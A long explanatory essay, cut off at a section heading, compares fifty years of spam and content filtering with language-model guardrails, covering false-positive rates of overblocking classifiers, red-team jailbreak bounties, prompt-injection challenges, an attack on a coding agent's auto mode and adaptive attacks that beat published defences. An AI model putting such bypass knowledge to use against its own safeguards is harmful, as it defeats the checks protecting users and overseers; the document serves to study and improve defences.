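# What Fifty Years of Spam, Profanity and Content Filtering Teach the Design of Language-Model Guardrails

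## Text filters from 1975 to 2026, and the terms needed to judge them

A text filter is an automatic system that decides whether a piece of text may pass. Email providers use filters to block junk mail, and game companies use them on children's chat. Since 2022, chatbot companies have also used them with language models, the programs that write a chatbot's answers. A guardrail is a filter, or a refusal trained into the model itself, that limits what a language model will accept or produce.

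The idea of filtering out unwanted messages is older than junk email. Jon Postel's *On the Junk Mail Problem* appeared in November 1975 as number 706 of the Requests for Comments, the memos in which engineers worked out how to run the Arpanet, the US government research network that was the forerunner of the internet. Each large computer, or host, connected to the network through a smaller machine, the IMP. A host couldn't tell its IMP to refuse a message, so it had to read whatever arrived. Postel worried mainly that a malfunctioning host might send so many messages that the receiving host would waste processor time rejecting them and traffic would slow for everyone else, but the memo also allows for sources that are "simply annoying".

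Postel proposed a list of sources to refuse. The IMP at the receiving end could hold the list, but unwanted messages would still cross the network and keep it busy. Alternatively, the IMP at the sending end could block them before they crossed the network and return a "refused" notice to the source. A host could count the undesired messages from each source per unit of time and request a block once the count passed a threshold. The host receiving the messages set the rule and could lift the block at any time. Postel did not explain how a host would identify undesired messages, a problem engineers have worked on ever since.

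### From the Arpanet to chatbots

The Arpanet still had no such list in early May 1978, when Gary Thuerk, a marketer at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), emailed the network's West Coast users an invitation to two product presentations in California. Goodman, Heckerman and Rounthwaite, in *Stopping Spam*, put the number of recipients at about 400 and call the message the first spam email. The internet entrepreneur Brad Templeton reproduces the message and the replies in *Reaction to the DEC Spam of 1978*. The addresses came from the network's printed directory. The mail program accepted only 320 of them, and the rest, including Postel's, spilled into the body of the message.

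The Defense Communications Agency, which ran the network, telephoned Thuerk's boss and sent out a notice in which it called the message a "flagrant violation" of the rule reserving the Arpanet for official government business. No machine filtered the message. Templeton thinks the angry reaction helped keep spam away for years. Users disagreed about what the offence was. One of them, Mark Crispin, wrote that he would not mind hearing about DEC's products over the network if the message had more technical content and less of a sales pitch, and he asked where to draw the line.

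The next stage took place on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion boards called newsgroups. Templeton's *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse* dates the first mass posting there to May 1988, when a user begged for college money in as many groups as he could find. The first posting that anyone called spam, as far as Templeton can tell, came from a program Richard Depew had written to delete posts that broke a group's rules. On March 31, 1993, a bug made it post 200 messages in a row to a group about running the network, much like the malfunctioning host that Postel had worried about. In April 1994, two Phoenix lawyers, Canter and Siegel, advertised their services for the US green card lottery in several thousand newsgroups. Their access provider, Netcom, cancelled the account, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*.

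Volunteers removed spam with programs that sent "cancel" messages to delete copies of a post. *Current Usenet spam thresholds and guidelines* (Skirvin and Lewis, 1998) gives the rule the volunteers followed. Each copy of a message scored the square root of the number of groups it went to, and the message's score was the total for all its copies. Two copies, one sent to 9 groups and one to 16, scored √9 + √16 = 7. A score of 20 within 45 days made the message liable to cancellation. Twenty copies sent to one group each would reach that score, but a single copy would have to go to 400 groups, which the software did not allow. The rule applied regardless of content, to advertisements and appeals for good causes alike. The volunteers had settled on the threshold by rough consensus, and the administrators of any site could ignore the cancels.

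For email, the equivalent was the shared blocklist, a list of senders or addresses to refuse. In 1997 the engineers Dave Rand and Paul Vixie started a list of network addresses that had sent them spam, and as word spread they began distributing it to others (Levine, 2010, *DNS Blacklists and Whitelists*). At first, networks that used the list blocked all traffic from the addresses on it. Vixie (2008), in *History Question*, credits a colleague, Eric Ziegast, with the version that caught on, in October 1997. Ziegast put the list into the domain name system, the internet's public directory of names and addresses, so that a mail server could look up each sender and refuse only the email. Each host would have kept its own list in Postel's scheme, but Levine points out that a manager who used the Rand and Vixie list handed part of the running of a server to whoever kept that list. Some lists later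 went badly wrong.

Chat services and web filters of the same decade checked words. *The Untold History of Toontown's SpeedChat* (Habitat Chronicles, 2007) is an account by one of the consultants Disney hired in 1996, when it was considering an online world for children. Disney's standard was "No kid will be harassed, even if they don't know they are being harassed." The consultants replied that no chat could meet it without exorbitant spending on human moderators. Somebody suggested an allowlist (here, a vocabulary of permitted words), but Disney's project manager had already seen one fail at a previous employer. Disney dropped the project. In 2002 it launched a menu of complete sentences, all written by the company, in its game Toontown. Players could say only these sentences to each other unless they had exchanged a secret code.

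Companies began selling web filters in the mid-1990s. The first ones relied largely on lists of forbidden words, according to *History and Development of Filters* (2004). If "breast" was on the list, the filter turned a search for breast cancer into a search for "cancer". According to *Internet Filters* (Heins, Cho and Feldman, 2006), parents, employers and schools bought these programs, but the vendors decided what to block. Some products offered more than 50 categories of objectionable material. In December 2000, the US Children's Internet Protection Act required schools and libraries that took federal money for internet access to install filters, for adults as well as minors. Heins and colleagues were campaigning for free expression and wanted the policy reversed, but it is hard to dispute their account that the law left private companies to decide what a library's readers could see.

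Email filters began to use classifiers between about 1998 and 2003. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort text into classes, here junk and wanted mail. Finn Brunton's history *Spam* quotes one early experiment on a mailbox of 222 messages, 45 of which the owner judged to be junk. By labelling the messages, the owner indirectly made the filter's rules. Such labels do not carry over well from one person to another. Brunton describes how researchers tried to build a test collection from the published email of Enron, the bankrupt energy company. They marked many stock tips, betting-pool announcements and religious mailings as spam, then came to suspect that these had been ordinary correspondence at Enron.

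Social media companies applied machine learning to their users' posts on a large scale in the 2010s. According to *Spam and Online Fraud*, a chapter of a textbook on platform safety, spam was the first abuse that users could report and the first that anyone fought with machine learning. Each platform sets the rules for all its users, and the rules differ between companies. YouTube's ban on spam, for instance, covers content that sells views or likes. In three months of 2024, Facebook removed 730 million pieces of spam, about seventy times the 10.5 million pieces of terrorist content it removed. These counts don't show how much spam stayed up or how many removals were mistakes.

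Companies that released chatbots to the public from 2022 onward began with existing tools. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) names two, OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective. Both are classifiers with a fixed set of categories, and neither suits long conversations. Developers then began using language models to judge what other language models read and write. *SoK* (2025), a survey, sorts guardrails by when they act (before the request reaches the model, while the model is computing, or after it has answered) and by whether they use fixed rules, a classifier or another language model.

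Who chooses the rules now depends on the layer. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the main providers' controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs classifiers on its own servers and has not published a full account of what they block. OpenAI gives developers a framework for building guardrails around their own applications and lets them choose the rules. A chatbot user may therefore be subject to rules from both the company that made the model and the company that built the application, and be unable to tell which rules caused a refusal.

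### Misses, false positives and the threshold

A filter can let harmful or unwanted text through, which is a miss, or block harmless text, which is a false positive. The mangled search for breast cancer was a false positive. Overblocking is a large number of false positives.

Classifiers usually give each text a score, for example between 0 and 1, rather than a yes or no, and the filter blocks any text that scores above a threshold. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) describes classifier guardrails as estimating the probability that an answer is harmful and withholding any answer whose estimate exceeds a set value. Postel's threshold was a count of messages and the Usenet threshold was a sum of square roots, but someone had to choose the number in each case.

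In an invented example, 10,000 requests reach a chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful. The classifier stays the same, and only its threshold changes.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Misses | False positives | Harmful share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 75% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 120 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 5 | 380 | 20% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 prevents 35 misses but adds 360 false positives. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A missed junk email wastes a second or two of the reader's time, while a false positive may hide a job offer, so a high threshold makes sense for spam. If the harmful requests are for help with a weapon, a company may well accept the 380 false positives at the lower threshold. It may even deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin.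 Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both.

The last column depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful or unwanted. In the invented case, the base rate is 1%, and the filter at the middle threshold catches 80% of harmful requests and blocks about 1.2% of harmless ones. If a filter with the same two rates screened 9,000 emails, 6,000 of them spam, it would block 4,800 spam messages and about 36 wanted ones. More than 99% of the blocked emails would be spam, whereas 40% of the blocked chatbot requests were harmful. If only one chatbot request in 10,000 were harmful, the filter would have an 80% chance of blocking it and would also block about 121 harmless requests.

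Email did have a base rate like that. Goodman and colleagues put spam at more than two thirds of email in the mid-2000s, and *Spam and Online Fraud* gives a more recent estimate of 45.6%. Dangerous requests to a chatbot are presumably far rarer, though nobody can count them directly. A filter that works very well on email can therefore annoy many harmless users when it guards a chatbot, even if it is just as accurate there.

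Anthropic went back and forth over this trade-off in the summer of 2026. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model whose hacking and biology skills it considered dangerous without safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a model of this class and had let only a handful of organizations use it. When a safeguard on Fable 5 blocks a request, an older model may answer instead, which is called fallback. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The share of sessions with fallback, less than 5%, doesn't measure the base rate, because it mixes real catches with false positives and leaves out the misses.

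Anthropic later suspended access to the model, then restored it with a stricter classifier that, the company acknowledged, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. Virology and toxicology stayed off limits. A drop that large suggests that many of the earlier blocks had stopped harmless work, or at least work the company was now willing to allow. The figure doesn't show how many misses the change let in, or whether anyone moved a threshold, because retraining the classifier or redrawing the list of forbidden topics can produce the same result.

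### Three jobs with one name

Much confusion about what the older systems can teach comes from using the word "filter" for three different jobs.

An email filter protects a recipient from a sender. The recipient wants the protection and can often look in the junk folder to see what the filter caught. Only the sender has a reason to attempt evasion, which means changing a text so that it gets past the filter but keeps its meaning or effect.

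A chat filter or a social media classifier protects a community from its own members. The writer and the reader may both want the text to get through, and they can work together to evade the filter. The operator sets one rule for everybody, including people who would have chosen a different one. Library web filters do the most similar job, but they restrain a reader who has requested a page.

A guardrail on a chatbot's answers restrains the operator's own system. The user who asks also reads the answer, and the person who needs protection is often outside the conversation, such as the owner of a computer that the answer would help someone break into. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer a request its guardrails should have stopped. The operator can retrain the model that writes the answers, an option email providers never had with spammers. Guardrails on what a model reads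 can face the same problem as email filters, which is an outsider sending a message the recipient did not want. In prompt injection, someone plants text in a web page or document, and an AI system that reads it follows the text as an instruction.

People disagree about what each filtering job teaches and how far its lessons carry over to another. Four views have the most support. One is that filtering is a contest that defenders can manage if they keep measuring their errors and updating their filters. Many security engineers answer that a filter cannot stop a determined attacker, so the system behind it has to be safe when the filter fails. Advocates of free expression see every block as a decision about speech and hold that the person blocked is owed notice, reasons and a chance to appeal. Others doubt that reading the text helps much, and hold that abuse stops when sending costs something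 and senders have to identify themselves.

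## The view that filtering is a contest defenders can manage

People who have run email filters make this case with the most confidence, because email survived. Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman (2007) reported in *Communications of the ACM* that spam grew from about 10% of all mail in 1998 to as much as 80% in 2007. Goodman and Heckerman worked at Microsoft, and services the size of its Hotmail might receive more than a billion spam messages a day. Even so, the three judged that most users by then found spam merely annoying and could keep using email.

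In 1998, when 10% of mail was spam, an unfiltered inbox held one spam message for every nine wanted ones. At 80%, it would have held 36 for every nine. A filter had to stop 35 of those 36, or about 97%, to keep the ratio at its 1998 level.

None of the three thought the work was finished. Spammers adapted to every improvement in the filters, and without constant new research the spam would have returned in large volumes. The three claimed that defenders who keep measuring and retraining can hold the spam people see at a level they will tolerate. Some builders of guardrails now make a similar claim about jailbreaks, and they use some of the same techniques.

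### How naive Bayes weighs the words of a message

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) described one of the first email filters that learned from examples. The 222-message experiment that Brunton quotes comes from this paper. Users of earlier products wrote their own rules and had to keep adjusting them as junk mail changed. Each rule also gave only a yes or no, with no score on which to set a threshold.

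Their method, naive Bayes, starts with old mail that someone has sorted into junk and wanted. For each word, the program divides the share of junk messages that contain it by the share of wanted messages that contain it, which gives the word's likelihood ratio. A word that appears in 20% of junk and 2% of wanted mail has a ratio of 10, while one that appears in 1% of junk and 20% of wanted mail has a ratio of one twentieth.

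When a new message arrives, the program starts from the prior odds, which are the odds that a message is junk before anyone looks at its words. It multiplies them by the ratio for each word to get the posterior odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

In an invented example, 80% of mail is spam, so the prior odds of spam are 4 to 1, and the filter blocks any message with a spam probability above 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. A message contains the word "free", which is ten times as common in spam as in wanted mail. This raises the odds to 40 to 1, or about 98%, and the filter blocks the message. The spammer then adds the word "meeting", which is twenty times as common in wanted mail as in spam. This lowers the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67%, and the message passes.

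A spammer who can't make the word "free" look less suspicious can still add harmless words to the same offer. The filter multiplies all the evidence together, and the sender chooses most of it, so a few harmless words can outweigh a suspicious one.

The multiplication is exact only if words occur independently within each kind of mail, which is the method's naive assumption. In practice, "free" and "money" often appear together, but the filter counts them as separate evidence, so its probabilities tend to be too extreme. Sahami and colleagues did not trust the exact figures, but a filter only has to put each message on the right side of the threshold.

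They set that threshold at 99.9%, or odds of 999 to 1, which is right for someone who would rather read 999 junk messages than lose one they wanted. In the invented example, the word "free" alone would not have blocked the message.

The filter also looked beyond single words to clues such as the time of sending and whether the address belonged to a university. On a collection of saved mail, it caught 98% of the junk and blocked no wanted messages. Sahami and colleagues then trained it on one person's mail from the previous year and tested it on everything that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages, or 80%, and blocked 3 of the 177 wanted ones. One of the three was forwarded spam, and the other two were news stories about hype. One mailbox over one week is a small test, but the drop between saved and live mail suggests that a guardrail tested only on collected examples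 may do worse in live use.

The programmer Paul Graham popularized the method in *A Plan for Spam* (2002). He started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 wanted ones, and counted every appearance of a word in wanted mail twice to help avoid false positives. The filter scored a new message on the fifteen words whose spam probabilities were furthest from neutral. The counts revealed clues that a person might never have thought of, such as the code for bright red text, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic word. On Graham's own mail, the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and had no false positives.

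Graham told an interviewer, Haskins, that the idea was not new and that the essay offered a version that worked well and was easy to build. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham points out that the better of two filters from 1998 had caught only 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. The comparison slightly favors the newer filter, since its results come from its designer's own mail.

One of the rare spam messages that got through Graham's filter contained "perl", "python" and "Morris", which looked innocent in his mail because he worked on programming languages and had a friend called Morris. Those words wouldn't have helped the spammer in most other people's mail, so Graham wanted each user to have a separately trained filter. A spammer can guess which words are innocent on average, but it is much harder to guess which are innocent for a particular reader.

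### The layers that Hotmail added

Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that twenty users had received and labelled by hand, then left it unchanged for many months. The filter worked until spammers learned which words to leave out and which to add.

By 2007 Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers every day to label a message they had received as spam or good. The labels gave the engineers a steady supply of new spam to train the filter on, and retraining it from scratch on more than a million messages took about an hour.

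The engineers had replaced naive Bayes as well. One of the newer methods, logistic regression, gives each word a weight and adds the weights up. Naive Bayes multiplies ratios, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms, but logistic regression adjusts all the weights together, so it can split the weight between two words that usually appear together. Methods of this kind could halve the amount of spam that got past naive Bayes. Scott Yih, a Microsoft researcher, cut that amount by a further 20% or more by training one filter to find the difficult messages and a second filter on those alone.

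For similarity matching, the provider collected known spam from user complaints and from trap addresses that should never receive legitimate mail, then blocked new messages that resembled it. A spammer who found one message that beat the word filter could no longer send it to hundreds of millions of people. Each copy had to be different, and every variation still had to get past the word filter. Neither layer was hard to beat alone, but Heckerman and his co-authors valued the combination because the easy way around one layer exposed the spammer to the other. Hotmail also used lists of bad sender addresses, which did not depend on the text.

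Whether defenders can manage the contest depends on whether attackers make lasting progress. Cormack ran a public programme that tested old and new filters on old and new email, and it found that the age of the mail made no material difference to performance. But filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail even a few weeks old. Both results would make sense if spammers were rotating through tricks without getting better overall. A defender who kept retraining would then not fall behind. The three authors thought this possible but not settled.

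In *Email Spam Filtering*, a review of the field, Cormack (2006) called filters "remarkably effective" given that nobody had a formal definition of spam. People seriously disagree about whether perhaps 3% of messages are spam, so below some error rate it is unclear what counts as an error.

### Email filters today

Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. (Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money.) The headline of Ramírez's (2026) interview with a Google executive, *Gmail bloquea 100 millones de intentos de phishing diarios*, gives a figure of 100 million blocked phishing attempts a day.

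Ten million messages a minute is about 14 billion a day. If one in a thousand gets through, about 14 million reach inboxes daily. Gmail had more than 2.5 billion users at the end of 2024, according to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, so the average user would see one missed message about every six months. Many users would say they see more. Google can only estimate the percentage of spam it blocks, because it doesn't know exactly how much it missed.

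The figure has barely changed in a decade, although it has not always measured the same thing. *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam* (Van Allen, 2015) based its headline on a statement by Google that less than 0.1% of the mail in an average inbox was spam. The share of an inbox that is spam differs from the share of spam that a filter blocks. If 80% of incoming mail were spam, a filter that blocked 99.9% of it would leave an inbox with 0.4% spam. Neither measure includes the wanted mail that ends up in the junk folder.

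Google works constantly to keep the rate up. In a paper for business customers, Google reports that 63% of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, so a list of yesterday's documents would miss most of today's. Defenders sometimes make progress. Users reported 35% fewer scams in their inboxes during the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier.

An independent test, *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), was less encouraging. It found that phishing messages were hard to block because they looked like ordinary invoices or bank notices and led to web pages that appeared harmless to automatic scanners. The makers of half the products tested kept their results private, so the published scores may overstate how well the industry's products work.

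Graham hoped filters would drive many spammers out of business. The argument was that at best 15 people in a million respond to spam, and filters could lower that number further or force spammers to tone down their sales pitches. That did not happen in the first five years, when spam's share of email kept rising. The later estimate of 45.6% is consistent with the idea, though filters may not be the cause. DEV Community, a site where programmers publish articles, reports that its spam peaked in the summer of 2025 and then fell, and credits its new language-model filter with deterring spammers. The peak came before the filter was fully in place, so this explanation is plausible at best.

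### From spam teams to guardrails

Some of the people who fought spam moved on to AI companies. AI Village's *AI Cyber League*, a 2026 guide to a contest in which teams build guardrails and attack each other's, traces AI security back to the spam teams at companies such as Google and Facebook. Pedram Keyani, a founding member of the Facebook team that began this work in 2007, now works at OpenAI. The Facebook team judged itself by how fast it detected and responded to new attacks.

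AI Village similarly proposes measuring how long attackers need to find a reliable way past the filter and how long defenders then need to respond. Noticing the bypass is the hard part, and experienced teams spend far more on it than on building models. The first response can be crude, such as a blocklist that holds back the attack while engineers retrain the classifier. AI Village applies the same standard to Claude Fable 5. It considers a jailbreak inevitable and judges Anthropic mainly by how quickly it patches.

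Guardrails began with refusal training. Developers collect harmful requests, including ones that their own testers have used successfully, and train the model to decline them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried this at Anthropic and found that what the model learned from one kind of input, such as ordinary text, did not reliably transfer to another, such as computer code. When they attacked a Claude model protected only by its refusal training, 86% of the jailbreaks worked. They had selected jailbreaks that worked on a model without such training, so the figure is little evidence of how the model handles plain harmful requests.

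Separate classifiers were the next layer. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) explained why Meta, the maker of the Llama models, did not simply reuse the tools that moderated online content. Those tools had fixed categories, customers could not retrain them, and they did not distinguish a user's words from an assistant's. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo. Only the answer is harmful, so the filter has to distinguish it from the question.

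Llama Guard is itself a small language model. It takes the conversation, a written list of forbidden categories such as criminal planning, and an instruction to judge either the user or the assistant. It outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe", plus any categories that apply. The probability the model gives to that first word serves as the score, so a developer can set a threshold as with a spam filter. During training, the researchers sometimes removed a category from the list and relabelled the examples that had violated it as safe. This taught the model to follow the written list, so developers could try their own categories without retraining it. On two public test sets, Llama Guard did at least as well as the existing moderation tools.

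Meta's testers labelled 13,997 prompts and their answers by hand, fewer labels than Hotmail asked for in a day. Llama Guard could work with so few because its underlying model had already learned language from other text. But the collection was unbalanced. About 48% of the prompts were harmful, surely far above the share in ordinary use, and only 89 concerned suicide or self-harm. Sahami and colleagues had encountered the problem of categories with too few examples in 1998. When they split junk mail into pornography and everything else, the share of junk that their filter caught fell from 94% to 77%, partly because each category had fewer examples to learn from.

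### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's system starts from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, and acquiring restricted chemicals is forbidden. Sharma and colleagues found that listing the allowed kinds was essential for keeping false positives down.

The researchers then use a language model without refusal training to write requests and answers of every kind on the list. The heading each example was written for serves as its label. Other programs translate and reword the examples or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. The researchers train two classifiers on this synthetic data and on harmless requests from contractors. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and, after every token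 (a word or part of a word), estimates the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. Once the estimate passes the threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The researchers chose the thresholds by trying many combinations and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false positives.

Hotmail had to wait for spam to arrive and for volunteers to label it. Anthropic can prepare for an attack nobody has tried yet by adding a line to the constitution and generating thousands of new examples. However, these invented requests may not resemble what users actually write, and the company rather than its users decides what counts as harmful.

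For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team a prototype, meaning to attack it with permission. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. The participants had ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. When the researchers required detail similar to the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six questions answered, even across all their reports.

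The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a usable product. The researchers expanded the list of allowed content, reset the thresholds and built smaller classifiers. The improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic opened a seven-day demonstration of its classifiers to the public in February 2025, according to its web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). No one got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of whom had found a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who got past at least one question had together spent about 3,700 hours on the attempt.

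Anthropic did not change the classifiers during that week. It said that in normal service it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers and fix any weakness those users found. The demonstration therefore tested a filter without the feedback loop that this view relies on. An automatic grader also told participants whether each answer was detailed enough to count, an advantage that real attackers lack.

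### A cheap probe in front of an expensive classifier

The output classifier in the first version judged answers without seeing the requests, and attackers found ways to make a harmful answer look innocent when read alone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the new one, less than half the rate. A vulnerability counted as serious if an attack got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

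The new classifier took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers looked for a way to use it less often. A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every token it reads or writes, and the system normally discards them. The researchers used a linear probe, which multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. This is logistic regression again, with the model's activations in place of the words of an email. They also averaged the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word wouldn't set off an alarm.

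The probe adds almost no computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token for an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

The probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the exchange classifier. The final decision gives the two scores nearly equal weight. A suspicious score from the probe triggers a second check rather than a refusal, so the system can tolerate many false positives from the probe. Fewer than one in a hundred escalated exchanges end in a refusal. The pairing also has some of the strength of Hotmail's layers, because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that attackers can manipulate a model's text more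 easily than its activations.

Evasion also made the model's answers worse. Of two attacks of the type that worked on the older design, one cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of advanced science questions from 74% to 32%, and the other cut it to 49%. Graham had similarly expected filters to force spammers to write less persuasive messages. The gap between the two attacks worried Cunningham and colleagues, who think attackers can probably find others that lower the score less.

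### What the figures count

| Version | Result against attacks | Refusals | Extra computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (2025) | No universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours | About 44% of traffic | High |
| Improved version (2025) | Automated jailbreaks succeeded 4.4% of the time | 0.38 percentage points more conversations | 23.7% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026) | No universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours | 0.05% of queries | About 1% |

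The hours are a total for all participants, which the researchers estimated from usage logs. For the prototype, the central estimate was 4,720 hours, and "more than 3,000" is the bottom of the range. The total counts a beginner's hour the same as an expert's, but expertise mattered. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that expert testers outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage system that preceded the final one, though doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

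Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the oldest design's rate, they would have found three or four. The improvement is probably real, but the numbers are small enough that luck could explain it.

The two low refusal rates are hard to compare. Across 5,000 conversations, the model's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers than without them. That is about 19 conversations, and Anthropic noted that the difference was not statistically significant. The 0.05% is the share of individual queries that the new system flagged during a month's trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic describes the change as an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries. But the researchers also measured the older design on production traffic and got 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third.

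The 0.05% refusal rate, like the fallback figure for Fable 5, includes both correct refusals and false positives. If one query in 10,000 were harmful and the system refused every one, four out of five refusals would still be mistakes. Most users would never notice mistakes on 4 queries in 10,000, but people who work in chemistry or biology would presumably see more of them.

Computing cost means the cost of running the classifiers as a percentage of the cost of running the model they guard. Anthropic calculated its 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model than the one in the 2025 test, which lowers the percentage for any classifier. Most of the saving is still real, because the new system costs 3.5% as much as the older design.

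### A tolerable rate

Missing a request for help with a weapon matters far more than missing a spam message, but Sharma and colleagues argue that one miss is rarely enough to do the harm. A beginner needs detailed and correct answers at many steps to make such a weapon, so the researchers concentrate on stopping universal jailbreaks and accept that some single answers will get through. In their simple model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting ten such answers in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They warn that the model is only illustrative. It treats the steps as independent, and an attacker who can retry a failed question or look up the answer elsewhere would do better.

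People who hold this view don't promise to stop everything. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, and Sharma and colleagues want monitoring and rapid repairs alongside their classifiers. AI Village writes that a perfect model "will never exist" and tells designers to plan for their model's failures. It recommends AI filters for services with heavy traffic and some potential for abuse, but says that catastrophic abuse calls for a more expensive solution. Anthropic built its classifiers to prevent help with weapons of mass destruction, so by AI Village's rule they can be only part of the defence.

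## The view that a filter cannot be relied on as a security barrier

AI Village tells designers to plan for their model's failures. Many security engineers go further and say that a filter should never be the only protection for something valuable. An attacker whose message is blocked can send another, and one that gets through may be enough.

In 2025 *The Economist* suggested that AI engineers copy the builders of Victorian England, who could not trust their iron and so made their structures stronger than necessary. In *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) mostly accepted the comparison for software built on language models but rejected it for security, where "99% is a failing grade". Bad iron fails at random, but an attacker looks for the 1% of attacks that work. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison gives the same failing grade to guardrail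 products whose makers claim they catch 95% of attacks.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a filter misses a share p of attacks and each try is independent of the others. The chance that it blocks n tries in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 1% and 100 tries, 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.366, and the attacker has a 63% chance of getting in.

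| Miss rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost certain |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | almost certain |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

If a filter is improved to miss only a tenth as many attacks, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This is a real obstacle if each attempt costs money or requires a new account, but hardly an obstacle if a program can send thousands of messages overnight.

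Sharma and colleagues also multiplied probabilities, and the result favoured the defender, because a beginner building a weapon needs many detailed answers in a row. Willison is thinking of attacks that need to work only once, such as getting an AI assistant to send out private files. An interview with the analyst firm RedMonk distinguishes moderation from security. Moderation keeps a model from saying bad things, and a 1% miss rate may be good enough for that. Security keeps an attacker from making the model leak data or misuse a tool.

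Real tries are not independent. A classifier normally gives the same text the same score, so sending a blocked message 100 times amounts to one try, and slight variations on it will mostly fail too. The 63% figure is therefore far too high for an attacker who keeps trying one bad idea, but it may be too low for one who learns from each refusal.

The miss rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose. A rate of 1% could mean that every attack has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, or that one method in a hundred always works and the others never do. In the second case, anyone who finds the working method can get past the filter every time and share the method with others.

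Willison's collection *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"* includes a challenge from the summer of 2026, run by Fernando Irarrázaval, in which about 2,000 people tried to make an AI assistant reveal a secret by sending it email. All 6,000 attempts failed. If they had been an independent random sample of the attacks that matter, fewer than 0.05% of such attacks would almost certainly succeed. Willison agreed that such attacks had become much harder, but wrote that the result "provides no guarantees" against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

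The other case involves Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs commands on a user's computer. Its filter, called auto mode, uses a classifier to check each action before the agent takes it. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a dangerous command the researchers had inserted, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of such commands. An outside firm ran 720 prompt-injection attacks against Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded.

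Before the end of the month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that worked 80% of the time. In a few runs the filter stopped the agent from shutting down the attacker's program. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not strictly prompt injection, so it fell outside what the 720 tests had covered. Attackers are free to use methods that the tests don't cover. Willison still thinks auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step, which is a fair defence of an imperfect filter because the people it replaced missed far more.

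*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of 12 published defences by testers who could adapt their attacks. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations had reported almost no successful attacks against most of the 12.

### A game in which the spammer pays for changes

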